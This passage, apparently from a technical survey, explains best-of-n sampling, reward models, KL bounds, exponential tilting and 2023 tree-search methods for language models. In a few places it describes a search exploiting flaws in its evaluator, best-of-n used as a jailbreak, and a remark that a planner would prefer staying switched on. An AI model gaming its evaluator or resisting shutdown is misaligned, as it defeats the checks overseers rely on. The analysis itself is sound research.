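Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built one of the first evaluators of this kind. They collected nearly 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on them. The reward model gives each summary a score *r*, and training adjusts the scores until the difference between two of them predicts which summary people prefer:

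P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used its reward model mainly to train the summarizer by reinforcement learning. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries. The paper also used the reward model for best-of-*n*, which requires no further training of the summarizer.

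In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made best-of-*n* their main method. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 of them. A single mistake ruins a solution. Extrapolation from their results suggests that a model would have needed about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems in one attempt, and their largest model had 175 billion.

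Cobbe and colleagues trained a second network, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to every training problem and labeled a solution correct if its final number was right, so some solutions with bad reasoning counted as correct. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one with the highest estimate. This raised performance about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier often relied on rather coarse cues.

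The generator also had to produce varied solutions. Longer fine-tuning kept improving its single best guess but lowered the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right, because the guesses became too alike. Fine-tuning therefore stopped after two passes through the data.

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which answered questions using a web browser, also used a reward model to pick among sampled answers. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) sampled programs for coding contests and discarded those that failed the example tests. Meta later fine-tuned Llama 2 on outputs selected by best-of-*n*. Other researchers have used best-of-*n* as a jailbreak, a way around a model's safety training.

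Cobbe and colleagues saw performance fall when they used more than 400 samples. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K with a different evaluator, whose scores kept rising after accuracy had peaked.

### The n-fold limit

Suppose that no two different answers have the same score. For an answer *y* that the base model gives with probability *p*(*y*), let *F* be the probability that one draw scores no higher than *y*, and *G* the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference *F* − *G* is then *p*(*y*). The program returns *y* when all *n* draws score no higher than *y* and at least one of them is *y*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write the probability of this as

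Pₙ(*y*) = *F*ⁿ − *G*ⁿ

Keeping the best of *n* samples can make an answer at most *n* times as likely as it was under the base model. The program can return an answer only if one of the *n* draws produced it, and each draw does so with probability *p*(*y*), so Pₙ(*y*) is at most *n* × *p*(*y*). The same limit applies to groups of answers. If one essay in a thousand contains flattery, the best of ten contains flattery at most one time in a hundred, however much the evaluator rewards it.

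Now suppose the evaluator gives the top score to one flawed answer, perhaps a proof with a well-hidden error, that has probability 0.001 under the base model. Then *F* is 1 and *G* is 0.999, so the program returns the flawed answer with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Samples *n* | Probability of returning the flawed answer | *n*-fold limit | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
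| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100% | 5.91 |

With 10,000 samples, the program returns the flawed answer practically every time. The quality of the other 99.9% of answers makes no difference, because the flawed one only has to appear once to be selected.

The same arithmetic explains why the method works well when the evaluator is right. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts include a success 63% of the time, and a good verifier will find it.

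The limit gives some protection. If an answer has a base probability of one in a billion, a best-of-1,000 search has at most a one-in-a-million chance of returning it, even if the evaluator gives it the highest possible score. A search through all possible answers would always return it. Quantilizers are designed around a limit of the same form.

### Distance from the base model

The *n*-fold limit concerns the worst case. Researchers more often report the average shift, as a KL divergence. If *q* is the distribution of answers that come out of the search, this is

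KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) )

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the search returns, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the search made each answer. It is zero if the search changes nothing. Developers try to keep it small because a model that stays close to its starting point mostly keeps its abilities.

For best-of-*n* the calculation is short if the base model has so many possible answers that it practically never gives the same one twice. Give each answer a percentile *u*, the share of the base model's output that scores below it. For a single random draw, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of *n* draws lies below *u* only if all of them do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹. This is also the factor by which the search multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile *u*.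 At the very top the factor is *n*, while at the median with *n* = 10 it is only about 0.02. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor:

KL = log *n* + (*n* − 1) × (average of log *u*) = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The last step uses the fact that log *u* averages −1/*n* for the best of *n* draws.

Going from 10 samples to 1,000 raises the KL divergence only about fourfold, from 1.40 to at most 5.91, while the probability of the flawed answer in the table rises more than sixtyfold. KL divergence is an average over all answers, so it can stay modest even when one rare answer becomes much more likely. A modest value is therefore weak evidence that a search won't select answers whose flaws its evaluator misses.

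Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as always exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. It is exact when draws never tie, and two copies of the same answer count as a tie. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and an evaluator that scores 1 higher than 0. Best-of-*n* returns 1 with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as *n* increases. For long texts the formula is usually accurate enough. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, which is about 0.02 for 100 samples and a δ of one in a million.

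Another common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the evaluator scores the search's answer above a fresh answer from the base model. Without ties, the win rate is *n*/(*n* + 1), because each of the *n* + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest. It is 90% with nine samples, and increasing to 99 samples adds only nine percentage points.

### Conditioning, reranking and maximizing on one scale

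When Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizer by reinforcement learning, they did not maximize the reward model's score alone. They subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model, partly to keep the summaries close to the sort the reward model had seen. With λ for the weight of the penalty, the aim is to find the distribution *q* that maximizes

E[*r*] − λ KL(*q*‖*p*)

where the average score E[*r*] is taken over answers drawn from *q*. The solution comes from rearranging terms. Define a new distribution

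*q*\*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/λ) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into λ log *Z* − λ KL(*q*‖*q*\*). The first term is fixed. The second is never above zero and reaches zero only when *q* equals *q*\*, so *q*\* is the best distribution. It is the base distribution multiplied by the exponential of the score, which mathematicians call exponential tilting. The guided diffusion planner in the previous section aims at a distribution of this form.

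A large λ leaves the base model almost unchanged. As λ shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer, the one a pure maximizer would return.

Conditioning also multiplies the base distribution by a factor, which is 1 for answers that meet the condition and 0 for the rest. This is the same as tilting with a score of 0 for answers that meet the condition and minus infinity for those that don't. If the base model meets the condition with probability *c*, conditioning makes every qualifying answer 1/*c* times as likely, and the KL divergence is log(1/*c*). Conditioning on something that happens one time in a thousand therefore gives a divergence of 6.91, so by this measure it changes the base distribution slightly more than taking the best of a thousand samples does.

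Return conditioning, which failed in the gamble, has the same form. It scores an action by the logarithm of the probability that the action leads to the requested return.

Best-of-*n* multiplies the base distribution by *n* *u*ⁿ⁻¹, which is exponential tilting as well, with (*n* − 1) log *u* in place of the score. The only thing that counts is an answer's rank. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example in which this matters. A model has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The methods compare as follows:

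| Method | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Best of 4 | 32% | 50% | 19% | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Exponential tilting | 47% | 19% | 34% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Conditioning on a score above 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0.30 | 1.39 |
| Maximizing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.82 | 3.00 |

Best-of-4 and tilting move equally far from the base model, but tilting has an average score a third higher. Half of best-of-4's outputs are B, which ranks above A but scores hardly better, whereas tilting concentrates its output on C.

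In some settings the gap closes. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, capped the KL divergence at Δ instead of penalizing it. The best distribution is again a tilted one. They proved that best-of-*n* with *n* = exp(Δ) approaches this distribution as answers get longer, if the model draws each token independently and the evaluator sums per-token scores. In a toy case with three possible tokens and answers ten tokens long, three samples came very close.

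Real language models choose each token based on earlier ones. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) extended the theorem to models whose next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, with scores that are sums over neighboring stretches of text. The KL divergence between best-of-*n* and the tilted distribution, divided by the length of the answer, goes to zero. They also showed that for single-token answers and two or more samples, the two distributions are identical only if the scores follow a particular exponential distribution, which has a maximum and decays below it.

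Both theorems need *n* to grow exponentially with length. A shift of 0.1 nats per token takes about 22,000 samples for a 100-token answer and 485 million for a 200-token one. The theorems therefore apply little to taking the best of 100 long essays, which shifts the whole essay by at most 3.6 nats, or about 0.006 per token at 600 tokens. They do explain why such a crude method can compete with reinforcement learning.

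Soft best-of-*n*, a small change to best-of-*n*, gets closer to tilting with realistic numbers of samples. It also draws *n* answers, but instead of always returning the best, it picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(*r*/λ). For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence from the tilted distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/*n*. With λ = 1, the numerator is 0.27, so a few samples are enough. With λ = 0.1, which optimizes more strongly, it is about 5,500, and the bound guarantees good accuracy only with many thousands of samples. Imitating a true maximizer takes more than 1/*p* samples, where *p* is the base probability of the top answer.

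*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses soft best-of-*n* to connect all these methods. Soft best-of-*n* becomes ordinary sampling when λ is very large, best-of-*n* when λ goes to zero, and exponential tilting when *n* goes to infinity. Best-of-*n* in turn becomes the pure maximizer when *n* goes to infinity, and so does tilting when λ goes to zero.

Whether best-of-*n* loses anything by using only ranks depends on how it is judged. Earlier theory used expected true reward and found it suboptimal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses win rate and proves that best-of-*n* is optimal by that measure, given a well-chosen *n* and a reasonable base model and reward model. Win rate is arguably the fairer measure because reward models learn from comparisons, but it is a poor one when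 a few answers are far better than the rest, as C is in the example.

### Is conditioning a kind of maximizing?

People interested in AI safety had debated the same mathematics in 2022, in the comments on Alex Turner's essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. Turner (2022) argued that an agent that searches all possible plans for the one its evaluator scores highest will find plans that fool the evaluator. In one of his examples, a child's only aim is his mother's approval as he imagines it. Once he is clever enough, he discovers that a strange scribble on a blackboard makes his model of his mother return a score of ten million.

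One commenter suggested that human planning is more like guided diffusion, in that it combines a model of plausible plans with a judgment of whether a plan would work. Maximizing the judgment without the model would produce adversarial noise. Another commenter, Charles Foster, complained that many people treat sampling from a conditioned model and searching for the highest score as the same thing, though they are "two very different pieces of code" with very different outputs.

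One commenter replied with the tilting argument. Conditioning is basically a search for the highest score with a penalty for departing from the base model, since maximizing expected utility minus KL divergence gives the base distribution times the exponential of utility. The commenter admitted that the match isn't perfect, because conditioning uses an indicator instead of an exponential, but expected most properties to carry over.

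After a private exchange, the two agreed on a version of the claim in which sampling under a condition is the same as sampling from the distribution that best combines closeness to the base model with meeting the condition. Foster still denied that this made conditioning a search, because it shows only that the conditioned distribution is the best distribution, not that an answer drawn from it is the best answer.

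A third commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose someone wants a 600-token essay praising a company. They could sample five essays and keep the one a sentiment classifier rates most positive, which should give something sensible. Or they could search all possible essays for the one with the highest sentiment score, after a penalty for being improbable under the language model. The commenter expected this search to produce the word "good" 600 times. One reason is that language models are unreliable on such strange text. But even a perfect model might give the repetitive essay a higher probability than any one natural essay. If each token of a natural essay has a probability of about 1/8, a particular 600-token essay has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁴². A model that produced the repetitive essay only once in 10²⁰ samples would still produce it far more often than that natural essay.

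The defender of the equivalence answered that the counterexample maximizes the wrong quantity. A KL divergence is not a charge on each improbable answer, and no rule for picking a single answer can reproduce it. The definition bears this out, because the penalty splits into two parts:

−KL(*q*‖*p*) = (average of log *p*) + (entropy of *q*)

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The counterexample keeps the first part and drops the entropy. With entropy included, the natural essays outweigh the repetitive text because there are so many of them, although each one is less probable. So the equivalence still holds, and so does Foster's distinction, because it concerns a choice among distributions.

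Someone else objected that the equivalence was empty, because any function can count as a search if the objective gives 1 to the function's output and 0 to everything else. The defender replied that his version, unlike the objector's example, lets the standard worries about maximizers carry over to conditioning. He was thinking of conditions with extremely low probability, or utilities with an extremely wide range. Foster thought such requests would mostly yield nonsense, because extreme scores tend to be errors. The defender thought this depended on how capable the system was, and that a more capable one might have large and robust effects on the world.

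In another part of the thread, one commenter argued that practical planners use softmax, which is exponential tilting applied to a choice among options, so the arguments against maximizers don't apply to them. Wei Dai replied that softmax will still choose staying switched on with probability close to 1 if the system scores it far above being switched off.

The range of scores strongly affects how often tilting returns the flawed answer, which has a base probability of 0.001. Suppose all other answers have equal scores and λ is 1. Tilting returns the flawed answer 0.3% of the time if it leads by 1 point, about half the time if it leads by 7 points, and 99.4% of the time if it leads by 12. Taking the best of 100 samples returns it 9.5% of the time in all three cases.

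## How was tree search added to language models in 2023?

Best-of-*n* scores an answer only when it is complete. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at the second step, the model still generates the other eight, and the next sample starts from the beginning. The Trajectory Transformer's planner had avoided this waste by discarding weak trajectories while building them. In 2023 several research groups did the same with language models, which had become good enough to suggest and judge individual reasoning steps.

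Programs of this kind build a tree in which the root is the problem, every other node is a partial solution, and each branch adds one step. In May 2023, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) searched over written reasoning, and *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had a model predict the results of its own actions. In September, *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) trained a separate evaluator to guide the search. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024), first released in October 2023, extended the search to websites and programming tools.

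| System | What a node holds | Where steps come from | Where scores come from | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | the problem and the reasoning so far | a language model | the same model, asked to judge | imagined |
| Reasoning via Planning (RAP) | a description of the current situation | a language model, or a list of legal moves | the same model, sometimes with a check against the goal | imagined |
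| Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) | the task, the actions so far and their results | a language model | the same model, plus feedback from the task | real |
| TS-LLM (Feng and colleagues) | the text so far | a small fine-tuned model | a trained value network | the text itself |

### Tree of Thoughts

At the time, the usual way to get a language model to reason was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its working before the answer. The model produces one line of argument and rarely backtracks. Yao and colleagues divided the working into steps, which they called thoughts, and searched over them. The designer chooses the size of a thought for each task. It should be small enough for the model to produce varied candidates (a whole book is too long to write coherently in one go) but large enough for the model to evaluate whether a candidate is promising (a single token is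 usually too small).

One model, OpenAI's GPT-4, does both jobs under different prompts. To get candidates, the program either samples several independently or asks for a list in a single reply, which avoids duplicates when thoughts are short. To score them, it asks the model to rate each partial solution separately or to compare several and vote. The breadth-first version then works like this:

```
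kept = the problem, with no steps yet
repeat for each step:
    candidates = every kept partial solution, extended by each proposed step
    score every candidate with the language model
    kept = the b candidates with the highest scores
return an answer completed from the best one
```

This is beam search over lines of text instead of tokens. It scores candidates using the model's evaluation of them in words, rather than a probability or a predicted reward.

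The best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, GPT-4 might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, or 4 + 9 = 13, which leaves 10, 13 and 13. For each candidate, the program prompts GPT-4 three times to judge whether the remaining numbers can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The numbers 10, 13 and 13 cannot make 24, so the program drops that branch if GPT-4 judges it correctly. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the puzzle.

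On 100 fairly hard puzzles, chain-of-thought prompting solved 4%, and a majority vote over 100 chains solved 9%. The tree search solved 74% when it kept five partial solutions at each step and 45% when it kept only one, so more than half of the gain came just from checking each step before taking the next. Many errors could be caught early, since about 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after their first equation.

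Yao and colleagues also gave chain-of-thought prompting 100 attempts per puzzle and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, as if a perfect evaluator had chosen the answer. This solved 49% of the puzzles. The tree search solved more, even though it relied on an imperfect evaluator of individual steps. It generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with 6,700 for the 100 attempts, but cost $0.74 per puzzle compared with $0.47.

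Success fell to 19% when the weaker GPT-3.5 filled both roles. It was 64% when GPT-4 proposed and GPT-3.5 judged, and 31% when the roles were reversed, so good proposals mattered more than good judgments in this game.

For crosswords, the program instead used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until the evaluator rates some remaining clue impossible, then backs up and tries another. It filled in 60% of the words correctly, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought prompting, and finished 4 of 20 puzzles. It would have finished 7 if it had returned the best board it visited instead of the one its rule picked. GPT-4 also rejected some correct boards because it didn't recognize rare words, such as "agend", which it took for a misspelling. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, GPT-4 already scored 86%, which left little room for improvement, and the search raised its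 score to 90%.

### Reasoning via Planning

In RAP, Hao and colleagues added a prediction of what each step would lead to. The same language model suggests actions as the agent and, given a different prompt, predicts the resulting situation as the world model. Their main test was Blocksworld, a standard planning problem where the program must restack blocks into a given arrangement. Each node in the search tree describes where the blocks are, and an action moves one of them. For school math, an action is a sub-question, and the next situation includes its answer.

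The search method was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which a researcher had invented for computer Go and which later became a core part of DeepMind's AlphaGo. In Go, the tree alternates between a player and an opponent. As Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, explain, the version for language models has no opponent and looks only for a good sequence of steps. Each round has four phases:

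1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the most attractive action at each node until it reaches a node with no children.
2. Expansion: the model suggests several actions there and predicts the situation after each, which adds new nodes.
3. Simulation: the program continues from a new node to an end point, at each step generating a few actions and taking the one with the best immediate reward.
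4. Backpropagation: the program passes the rewards back up the path and updates its estimate of every action along it.

In the selection phase, the most attractive action *a* at node *s* is the one with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *w* √( ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*) )

*Q* is the current estimate of the reward that follows the action, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the node, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the action from that node, and *w* sets how much weight exploration gets. Suppose the search has visited a node ten times. It tried action A eight times, with an estimate of 0.6, and action B twice, with an estimate of 0.4. If *w* is 1, A scores 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and B scores 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the program tries B. If B's estimate stays at 0.4, the program tries it three times before returning to A. Unlike beam search, which discards candidates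 permanently, MCTS can return to a branch that looked poor at first.

The rewards come from several sources. One is the log-probability the model assigns to an action, which Hao and colleagues treat as the model's instinct. Another is the share of sampled answers to a sub-question that match the most common answer. A third is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct. The designer can also add a task-specific reward. For Blocksworld, RAP combined the log-probability with the number of goal conditions that the predicted arrangement meets, plus a very large bonus for meeting all of them.

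Hao and colleagues used LLaMA-33B, an open model from Meta with 33 billion parameters. The figures are the share of problems solved, grouped by the minimum number of moves needed to solve each problem.

| Method | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 attempts right | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
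| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 rounds | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 rounds | 100% | 88% | 42% |

With 20 rounds, RAP solved 64% of the 201 problems and GPT-4 about 48%. On the hardest group, they solved nearly the same share. RAP also had two aids that the chain-of-thought models lacked. A program listed the legal moves in every position, so RAP could not propose an illegal one, and the reward compared each position with the goal. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these aids from the effect of the search.

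Without them, the gains were smaller. On GSM8K, RAP reached 48.6% after ten rounds, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote over ten ordinary chains. Combining the answers from all ten rounds raised RAP to 51.6%. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, RAP got the whole proof right 78.8% of the time, up from 64.8%.

RAP's tree doesn't represent chance, because each action leads to a single predicted situation. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same simplification in four later systems. This simplification suits blocks and arithmetic, but in the gamble from the first section, such a tree would contain one predicted result of the bet and treat it as certain, as the Trajectory Transformer's planner does with its predicted states.

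### Searching with real actions

LATS has no world model. The program carries out each candidate action, such as a web search, a click in an online shop or a test run of some code, and stores what comes back in the new node. Selection uses the same formula as RAP. The language model then scores each new node after seeing the real result, and the program combines this score with a measure of how often the model proposed the same action:

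*V* = λ × (model's score) + (1 − λ) × (agreement among samples)

The program continues to the end of the task, checks whether the attempt succeeded, and passes that outcome back up the tree. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program includes the note in later prompts.

Any tree search has to return to earlier nodes and try something else. With pure text this is trivial, because the program can supply the earlier text again. With real actions, the environment must also return to its earlier state. Zhou and colleagues list this requirement as one of their method's two main limitations, along with the amount of computation it needs, but argue that many tasks meet it, including programming and web search. A sent email or a completed payment can't be taken back, however. The search also tests actions by carrying them out, including many that never become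 part of its final plan, whereas RAP only simulates them.

HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, gave the largest gains. With GPT-3.5, a single run of ReAct, a standard way of alternating reasoning with tool calls, answered 32% correctly. Taking the best of 50 runs raised this to 38%, and LATS reached 63%. In this test, however, every method received feedback on whether its answer was right, and LATS stopped once it found a correct one. The 63% therefore measures how often the search found a correct answer within 50 attempts with a perfect checker. Removing the model's own scores cut the result to 37%, so the checker alone was not enough to guide the search.

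In WebShop, a simulated store with over a million products, LATS bought an item that met every requirement for 38% of shopping requests, compared with 32% for the best of 30 ReAct runs. The test had only 50 requests, so the difference is three purchases. The average score, which gives credit for partly suitable items, rose more clearly, from 59.1 to 75.9.

Zhou and colleagues tested LATS on programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model wrote its own tests, and the search used the share of tests passed as its reward. GPT-4 solved 80.1% of the problems unaided and 92.7% with LATS, then a record. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8%, more than GPT-4 without it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that GPT-4 took ten times as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, and concludes that on this test the search improved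 results more than a tenfold increase in training did. It also estimates that the search used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

### A trained evaluator and a fairer comparison

These three systems mostly got their scores by prompting a language model, which works only if the model can judge the task well. Feng and colleagues instead followed AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go through self-play by combining tree search with a value network, which estimates from a position how well the game will end. Their system, TS-LLM, has a similar network for unfinished text. Like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, this network was trained on sampled solutions to training problems, and it learned to predict a solution's final reward from each partial solution. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and a target computed from that reward.

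A small trained evaluator guided the search better than a much stronger prompted model. With a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model proposing the steps, the search solved 64.8% of Game of 24 puzzles using the trained evaluator and 21.0% using GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, it solved 52.5% and 45.8%, respectively. The trained evaluator had the advantage of training on the same kinds of problems, while a prompted model can be used without that training.

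Because the network can score unfinished text, the search doesn't have to complete an answer before passing a value back up the tree. In the variant closest to AlphaZero, the program runs several rounds of search, commits to one step, and searches again from there. It chooses each step at random, favoring those the search visited most. Trees could be up to 64 steps deep, while Feng and colleagues give the limit as 10 for Tree of Thoughts and 7 for RAP.

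They also objected that earlier papers had compared methods by the number of complete answers, which ignores the branches that a tree search generates and throws away. So they gave ordinary sampling a token budget similar to or larger than that of the main searches, and used the same kind of trained evaluator to choose among the samples or weight their votes.

| Task | One greedy answer | Samples plus evaluator | Best-scoring step each time | AlphaZero-like search |
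|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 51.9% |
| Game of 24 | 12.7% | 50.6% | 64.8% | 63.3% |
| PrOntoQA | 48.8% | 83.2% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Chess endgames won | 58.1% | 73.8% | 67.8% | 96.9% |
| Reward-model score of a text | 0.32 | 1.52 | −1.30 | 2.22 |

Tree search lost its advantage on GSM8K, which surprised Feng and colleagues. It kept its advantage on the other four tasks, and the gain was largest in chess endgames, where a solution can take up to 50 moves. Taking the best-scoring step each time did worse than reranking on the two deepest tasks, and in the last row it did worse than no search at all. Looking further ahead seems to have corrected some of the evaluator's mistakes about individual steps.

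### Why stepwise search is stronger than reranking

The *n*-fold limit on best-of-*n* helps to explain these results. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and at each step a program samples five continuations from the base model and keeps the best. The search can then make each step at most 5 times as likely as under the base model. These factors multiply, so the search can make a whole solution up to 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) times as likely.

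The program generates 50 steps in all, as many as in five complete answers, for which the limit is only 5.

A full tree with five branches at each of ten steps contains 5¹⁰ paths, and each path on its own is an ordinary sample from the base model. Stepwise search selects from these paths without generating most of them. Wider beams and MCTS on such a tree are also limited to the same 5¹⁰ paths.

The average shift also grows, but by less. Keeping the best of five at a step adds at most log 5 − 4/5, or 0.81, to the KL divergence. Ten steps can therefore add as much as 8.1, while keeping the best of five complete answers adds at most 0.81. Best-of-*n* would need about 8,900 complete answers to reach a divergence of 8.1.

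If the evaluator is good, the gain is large. Suppose each of the ten steps is right half the time and one mistake ruins the answer. A single attempt then succeeds about once in a thousand. If a perfect evaluator picks from five complete attempts, the chance of success is 0.5%. If it picks from five tries at each step, at least one try is right 31 times out of 32, so the chance of getting all ten steps right is (31/32)¹⁰, or 73%.

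However, the evaluator now has to be right ten times in a row. If it passes over an available right step one time in ten, the chance of success falls from 73% to 25%. The search also amplifies errors as strongly as successes. If each step of a flawed ten-step argument has a probability of 0.2, the base model produces the whole argument about once in ten million attempts. Drawing five complete samples raises this to at most one in two million, but stepwise search returns the argument almost 2% of the time if each flawed step scores higher than any alternative.

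The five-fold limit per step also depends on the candidates being independent samples from the base model. When a program lists all legal moves, as in RAP's Blocksworld, the search can consider a move that the model would almost never generate, so the limit does not apply.

### What later tests found

The first results did not show how much of the improvement came from search and how much from extra computation. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reran LATS with GPT-4 on HumanEval and reported an average of 88.0%, a little below the published 92.7%, at a cost of $134.50 for the 164 problems. A simple baseline called "retry" solved 92.0% for $2.51, and another called "warming" solved 93.2% for $2.45, so LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming. GPT-4 already solved most HumanEval problems in one attempt, which favors simple methods, so these results are weak evidence about tasks with long chains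 of dependent steps.

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) compared reranking, repeated correction and tree search while varying how accurately the evaluator told good candidates from bad. They found that the more elaborate methods needed an evaluator with at least 90% accuracy to improve noticeably on reranking. With real language models as evaluators, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower and gained almost nothing. This fits the arithmetic above, in which an error rate of one in ten per step removes most of the benefit.

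The 74% success rate that Yao and colleagues reported for Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24 depended on GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, they reported 19%. Other groups got similar results when they tested the method with GPT-3.5, with Zhou and colleagues reporting 20% and Feng and colleagues 15.5%.

Tree search also depended on people who understood each task to define what counted as a step, and often what counted as progress. For the Game of 24, they divided every solution into three equations. For crosswords, the program translated the filled-in words into letter constraints on the remaining clues. RAP relied on a list of legal moves and a comparison with the goal.

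Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) tested the methods with less help in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, running small open models under tight limits on the number of model calls. They left out the Game of 24 because over 40% of the steps their smallest model proposed in that game were invalid. In Blocksworld, the program sampled moves from the model and scored them without a goal check. Depth-first search with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 20.0% of the two-move problems and 9.2% of the six-move ones. RAP had solved all of the two-move problems with an older but larger model. The budgets and models differ too much to say how much of the gap is due to the missing aids.

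Pendurkar and Sharon did better with Levin tree search, which needs no separate evaluator. It always extends the partial solution with the lowest ratio of depth to probability under the base model. This raised the two figures to 33.3% and 17.8%, and accuracy on PrOntoQA from 49.0% to 70.4%. The number of nodes the search expands before finding a finished answer, correct or not, is guaranteed to be at most that answer's depth divided by its probability. For example, if a four-step answer in the tree has a probability of 0.1, the search expands at most 40 nodes before finding it.

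By August 2026, when Wei and colleagues reviewed the field, researchers routinely reported gains of 10% to 40% from MCTS-based methods in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the final answer reliably. These gains were measured against greedy decoding, which takes the model's most likely token each time. For open-ended writing the gains were usually marginal. Wei and colleagues often preferred reranking or a small majority vote when problems were short, evaluators were weak or checking answers took a lot of computation. They also found the published gains hard to compare, because papers did not separate the effects of model size from those of the computation used for evaluation and for checking answers. They asked researchers to report the computation spent on generating, scoring and verifying separately.

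## Does the search stay outside the model or move into it?

The tree searches of 2023 were ordinary programs that called a language model many times, and they helped mainly on tasks with a reliable way to check answers. In formal mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, researchers have since kept the search program and given it far more computation. For general-purpose reasoning models, developers have used reinforcement learning to train the model to try, check and backtrack by itself in one long text.

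Wei and colleagues point out that a search program uses reward to guide work on a single problem and leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead uses reward to change the model's parameters, which influences every later answer. Some systems use reward in both ways.

### AlphaProof

One of these is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. It searches for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each state lists the available assumptions and the remaining goals, and each action is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one step. Lean executes the tactic and returns the new state, so the search never has to predict the outcome, which is deterministic.

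A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so the return is minus the number of tactics left. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs, and then the return is that of the part that needs the most tactics. If one part takes three tactics and another takes seven, the return is −7.

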